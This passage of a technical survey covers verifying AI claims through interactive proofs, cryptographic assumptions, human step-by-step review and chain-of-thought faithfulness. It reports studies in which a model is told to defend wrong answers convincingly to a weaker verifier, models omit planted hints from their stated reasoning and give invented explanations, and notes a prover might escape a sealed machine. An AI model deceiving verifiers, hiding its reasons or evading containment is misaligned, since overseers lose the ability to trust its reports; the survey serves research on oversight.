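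As with two isolated provers, the verifier can't confirm any of this from the replies. The theorem also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, which for a real model means copying that state before every question. The prover in the experiments was an ordinary program, so we don't yet know how well a language model can do the job.

### Whether to trust cryptography instead

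Guan and colleagues give two reasons for not using the short cryptographic proofs that blockchains use. Those proofs don't handle computations that consult an oracle, and their soundness depends on unproven assumptions, which AI is now testing. The paper cites two results from October 2026.

The first is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) for *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed positive number. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, roughly as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). Guan and colleagues described the result as still under review. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports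 that the proof checker Lean has verified a version with a slightly weaker bound. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described a simpler proof.

This algorithm doesn't threaten any system in use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

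The second result affects cryptography. Many digital signatures and key exchanges are secure only if nobody can efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, which means working out how many times someone added a point on a curve to itself. Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues built on the new 3-SAT algorithms to find a subexponential algorithm for this problem. Doubling the length of a key squared the work required by the best general attacks known before, but for very long keys it adds less protection against a subexponential attack.

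There may be stronger attacks that aren't public. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which doesn't use elliptic curves. It referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, based on the agency's list of algorithms to look for. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the alternatives that the new advisory allows. US officials say the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, supported a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*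 (2026).

The consequences for each protocol described so far depend on the assumption it uses. A proof system that commits to its data with elliptic curves would lose its soundness if the assumption about those curves failed. Merkle trees need only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, and none of these published results is an attack on hash functions. Sable, Flock and the shortest protocol of Chen and colleagues all use Merkle trees. The updatable proofs of Goldwasser and Kalai rely on learning with errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A new result about lattices appeared on 1 December, but Valsorda calls it completely theoretical.

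The timing of an attack also matters. In a live exchange, a commitment has to hold only until the conversation ends, because a prover that breaks it later can't change what it has already sent. A single-message proof lacks this protection because anyone who breaks its assumption can produce convincing proofs of false claims. A verifier could then keep trusting a proof only if it knew the proof was older than the attack.

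Rewinding removes the mathematical assumption but requires the verifier to seal the prover's machine completely. A model that can find new attacks on hash functions may well find it easier to exploit a flaw in a virtual machine. A cautious verifier could use both methods, asking for a Merkle root of each string and still rewinding the prover before every question. A cheating prover would then have to break the hash function and escape the rewinding, but hashing would take up much of the time that rewinding alone saves the honest prover.

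## Questioning a written argument step by step

Most people who question a language model can't rewind it and don't have a second model to argue the other side. They read an argument, ask about the parts that look doubtful, and then decide whether to believe the conclusion. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc worked out when such a conversation can justify accepting a claim. In their model, the claim is true or false whatever the person thinks, and the person may make mistakes when checking it. This differs from debate and from spot-checked computations, where human judgment defines the right answer.

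If the person accepts, the review certifies the claim, up to a stated chance of error, but not how the model arrived at it.

### Adding up evidence

The claim and any records it refers to stay the same throughout the review. In each round the person asks a question, the model replies, and the person carries out a check that passes or fails. Three numbers describe a check:

- *q* is the highest probability with which a false claim can pass when the person makes no mistake, whatever the model replies.
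- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model defending a true claim gives an adequate reply.

A false claim fails if the person checks correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). In the worst case, every bungled check passes. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

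*q*′ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q*′. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the tolerated probability of accepting a false claim. If *δ* is 0.05, the threshold is 20. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. Purely clarifying questions leave the evidence unchanged.

### Why false claims rarely reach the threshold

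Suppose the claim is false and the current evidence is *M*. After the next check, the evidence is either *M*/*q*′, with probability at most *q*′, or zero, so its average is at most *M*. The evidence is therefore a supermartingale, a sequence that never rises on average.

The evidence for a false claim reaches 1/*δ* with probability at most *δ*. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, stakes all of it on every bet and never gets better than fair odds. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, the average final amount can't exceed $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

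If *q*′ were the same in every round, one could multiply the probabilities. The supermartingale argument also covers a person who switches between kinds of checks in response to the model's replies and stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. The person only has to choose *c* before the review and *q* before each question. The bound holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and adapts every reply, as long as the values of *q* and *c* are correct.

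A true claim can fail any check if the model replies badly or the person makes a mistake. An honest model passes each check with probability at least *ac*. If *K* passes are enough to reach the threshold, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)^*K*. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

### A review that works and one that doesn't

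Suppose a model multiplies two large matrices *A* and *B* and gives *C* as their product. Rusins Freivalds published a quick test for this in 1977. A person picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, asks the model for *Bt*, *A*(*Bt*) and *Ct*, and checks the replies with a calculator. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Bt*) equals *Ct*.

For example, if *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4). Suppose the model's *C* has a 5 in place of the 4. With *t* = (1, 0), both results are (3, 7), so the test passes. With *t* = (1, 1), the results are (5, 11) and (5, 12), so the test fails. The test catches the error whenever the second entry of *t* is 1, so *q* = 0.5. For matrices of any size, a wrong product fails the test at least half the time.

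Now suppose the model has written a conference schedule and claims that it meets 20 requirements, including that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the model for the schedule entries that show it is met. If the schedule violates only one requirement, the organiser has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it in each round, so *q* = 0.95.

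The table compares the two reviews for *δ* = 0.05, with adequate replies 99% of the time.

| | Matrix product | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| *c* | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| *q*′ | 0.525 | 0.955 |
| Passed checks needed | 5 | 66 |
| Highest chance of accepting a false claim | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | about 74% | about 0.05% |

For the schedule, tolerating a few failed checks wouldn't help. A true claim is guaranteed to pass each check only 89.1% of the time, while a false one may pass 95.5% of the time, so counting passes can't separate the two. Checking the whole list once would take 20 checks instead of 66, but an organiser who is right 90% of the time could still miss a single violation 10% of the time. The remedy is to make mistakes rarer. If a comparison tool and tidier records raised *a* and *c* to 99.9%, 59 random checks would be enough,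 and a true claim would pass with probability at least 89%.

The threshold of 20 also doesn't mean that an accepted claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 matrix products, of which only 100 are right. The reviewer might accept 74 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones, so a third of the accepted products would be wrong. The guarantee covers only one review of one claim. If a model keeps submitting new false claims, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one accepted after 14 attempts.

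### Following up on suspicious replies

Random checks don't depend on the model's earlier replies. A person who gets a strange reply will want to follow up on it, but the probability that such a follow-up will expose a false claim is unknown, and the model's replies may steer the person towards questions that won't expose it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore mix the two kinds of question. In each round, the person asks a random reference check with probability *λ*, fixed before the round, and otherwise asks a follow-up based on the conversation. If a reference check exposes a false claim with probability at least *ρ*, then *q* = 1 − *λρ*, even if every follow-up is useless. The model sees only the question, not how the person chose it, so it can't behave better only on reference checks.

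This freedom makes the review longer and weakens its guarantee for true claims. If the person reviewing the matrix product follows the conversation half the time, *q* rises to 0.75, the review needs 12 passes instead of 5, and the guarantee falls from 74% to 48%. In the paper's example, a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time. The organiser has time for 20 passes, but reaching the threshold takes 332 if every question is random and 1,663 if only one in five is.

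The person could also count five random checks as evidence and ask any number of follow-up questions that don't count. Rejecting the claim over a bad answer to a follow-up would preserve the bound on the chance of accepting a false claim, since extra rejections can't raise that chance.

### Whether people can do the checks

Splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a product of 20-by-20 matrices that take the same total effort. The first is to multiply the matrices again, which exposes any error if done correctly. They assume a person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, leaving a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. The second is to run Freivalds's test five times, which reduces that chance to 3.3% and still accepts a correct product with probability at least 91%.

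These figures come from an assumed formula for mental effort. Halving the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication lowers its error to 3.4%, which makes both methods good enough. The comparison also doesn't show that conversation helps, because a person can run Freivalds's test on a finished result without asking the model anything. A conversation may still save effort by letting the person request only the details they need.

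Nobody has measured *c* for reviews like these. An average from a user study wouldn't be enough, because *c* has to hold after every possible conversation, even one where the model's replies are accurate but hard to follow. Earlier experiments give some reason for caution. In a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. In 2024, Si and colleagues found that explanations from language models made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

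### One model questioning another

The same three researchers had published *Trust but Verify*, a version with a language model as the verifier, in May 2026. An earlier section describes its rules and main results. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover, the verifier accepted 77% of the answers on GPQA Diamond, and 84.2% of those were right.

The paper's appendix gives different figures for Sonnet and Haiku, with 54.5% of answers accepted and 93.5% of those correct. The September paper uses the appendix figures. The results seem to depend heavily on details of the setup.

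Other methods can also pick out a model's more reliable answers. The table shows the main results with Sonnet 4.6 as the model under test.

| Which answers count as reliable | Share of answers | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet accepts its own answer after playing both roles in one reply | 63% | 83.9% | 1 |
| Haiku accepts the answer | 77% | 84.2% | about 3 |
| Haiku accepts after instructions to challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | about 6 |
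| Eight independent attempts all agree | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |
| Three copies agree after two rounds of discussion | 95% | 85.7% | 9 |
| The answer survives repeated self-criticism | 93% | 82.6% | up to 5 |

Eight independent attempts gave the most accurate selection but needed more than twice as many calls as ordinary questioning. The two methods also catch different mistakes. All eight attempts agreed on a wrong answer for 12 questions, and the stricter Haiku did not accept 8 of those answers. Haiku accepted 13 wrong answers in total, and the eight attempts had disagreed on 9 of those questions. Both methods indicated a reliable answer in 54% of cases, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

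A stronger verifier can make the selection more useful. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover, replacing the small Gemini Flash-Lite verifier with GPT-5.5-pro and allowing up to six attempts raised the share of accepted answers from 57% to 75%, and their accuracy stayed at 97.3%. But the number of calls per question rose from about 4 to about 29.

On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's questioning no longer helped tell right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers it accepted, 15.2% were right, compared with 22.3% of the others. The 95% interval for this difference just includes zero, so Haiku's acceptance may have been uninformative rather than a sign that an answer was wrong. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, by contrast, 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with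 31.0% of the rest.

A possible explanation is that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. *Trust but Verify* calls the failure a warning sign that requires no answer key. But comparing the accuracy of accepted and rejected answers requires knowing which are right, so a user with new questions wouldn't see the warning.

### Defending wrong answers on purpose

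The September paper also tests dishonest provers. The researchers gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one, without telling Haiku. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). When they also instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and told it that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer 18 times (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

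Haiku had accepted 7 of the 47 answers (14.9%) that Sonnet got wrong while trying to answer correctly. Honest mistakes may have passed more often than deliberate errors because they occur mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is weak too, while the deliberate errors also covered easy ones. The numbers are small, though.

None of these rates is a soundness bound. Like the results for trained verifiers, they are averages over questions and cover only particular provers. More fundamentally, Haiku carries out no check with a known chance of failing when the claim is false, and may even accept an answer before asking anything, so there is no value of *q* to put into the formula.

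The example conversation in *Trust but Verify* shows the problem, because Haiku has only its own knowledge to judge Sonnet's replies by. The question is how to design a quick test for a retrovirus, a virus that stores its genes as RNA. Sonnet, which has the right answer, says that the test must convert the RNA to DNA before sequencing it. Haiku objects that modern machines can read RNA directly, but accepts Sonnet's reply that conversion is the standard, validated method for clinical kits. The objection was a good one and the reply may be true, but a false reply in the same confident style might have persuaded Haiku equally well.

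### Whether the argument describes the process

Suppose the claim under review is "this argument describes how I reached my answer". A model might settle on its answer for some other reason and then write a valid argument for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for cases where the model determines its answer before writing the reasoning. If the answer is wrong, the argument must contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow, which questions could expose. But an argument for a right answer may contain no mistakes. Every check of its steps would then pass, so *q* and *q*′ are both 1, and the evidence is still 1 after a thousand questions.

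Researchers studying faithfulness therefore need to know something about what actually caused an answer. One method is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When the same team trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models used the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

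*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in between 39.7% and 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Across models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggested answer and 35.5% when it appealed to consistency. These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment, since three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

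Young also searched for keywords that mention the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A verifier that, like Haiku, reads only what the model presents would miss most of these acknowledgments.

Even if a model mentioned every hint, its reasoning might not fully describe how it reached its answers, because the test covers only one known influence and the model could leave out others.

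### Asking the model why

An obvious follow-up is to ask the model for its reasons. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would report a reason they had planted. They asked for lists that almost always included Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, then inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning telling it to leave him out. Some of the reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

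| Model | Kept the item despite the reason (extreme / plausible) | Admitted the reason when asked (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The planted sentences clearly influenced the answers, so written reasoning does affect what a model answers. But the models usually gave some other explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. In one of the rare cases where a model admitted the influence, it described an instruction in its private reasoning, which suggests that the planted text was still available to it.

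The team seems to have asked the question for all 30,000 responses, including those that still listed the item. Excluding those could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to as much as 63% for plausible reasons but only to about 7% for extreme ones. Hao and colleagues also counted only clear admissions that the planted reason was the model's own. All three models are open-weight, and the smallest has 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

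A follow-up question can also create the choice it asks about. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game in which a model is meant to pick a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later for the number, it answers 7. If someone repeats the game with no randomness until the last question, then samples the model's reply at random, the model may give different numbers in different runs, although its state before replying was identical in all of them. The 7 therefore can't have been a choice the model made at the start of that run. Shkolnikov calls it an error to treat such a later report or explanation as evidence of an earlier decision.

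Asking a model more questions doesn't establish whether it had picked a number before answering. After replying "above 5" and "odd", it can name 7 or 9 to fit, even if it hadn't picked one. Restoring the model to the same saved state before each question would stop it from fitting new replies to old ones, and might expose contradictions. But consistent replies would show only that the saved state determines them, not that the model had picked a number.

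Asking models in advance which questions a recommendation will depend on doesn't work reliably either. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, and the models' answers had little to do with the questions on which their repeated attempts disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion.

A frank explanation also doesn't mean that the model understands its own judgments. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which text a teenager had written, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations and used words like "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions. It was also the least accurate and the most confident in its guesses.

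*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people can also give convincing reasons for choices that an experimenter has secretly swapped. Models do seem to have some access to their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted representations of known concepts into models' activations and found that the models could sometimes notice and name them. But he had to insert the concepts himself to know what a correct report would be, because nobody can distinguish real introspection from invention through conversation alone.

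### Testing an explanation on new cases

An explanation can still be useful if it predicts what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models cases such as a patient's medical profile and asked for a decision and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

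(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 75% to 80% removes a fifth of the errors, so it scores 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain information about its decisions that an outsider can't infer.

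However, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the new case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A verifier could combine this approach with the evidence rule. Suppose a model states a rule for its decisions, and the claim is that the rule predicts its answer on more than 90% of a fixed list of cases. The verifier draws a case at random, works out what the rule predicts, and runs the model on that case in a new conversation. If the claim is false, each draw has at least a 10% chance of showing a mismatch. If *δ* = 0.05 and a program compares the answers without mistakes, 29 passes would be enough. A rule that is right on 99% of cases would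 pass all 29 draws about 75% of the time.

Each draw requires one run of the model. If the model is hosted, the verifier would also need proof that the provider ran the same network each time, which the proofs of a forward pass can supply. Acceptance would then certify how well the rule predicts the model's answers on that list. It wouldn't show that the model follows the rule internally, since two different mechanisms can give the same answer in every case.
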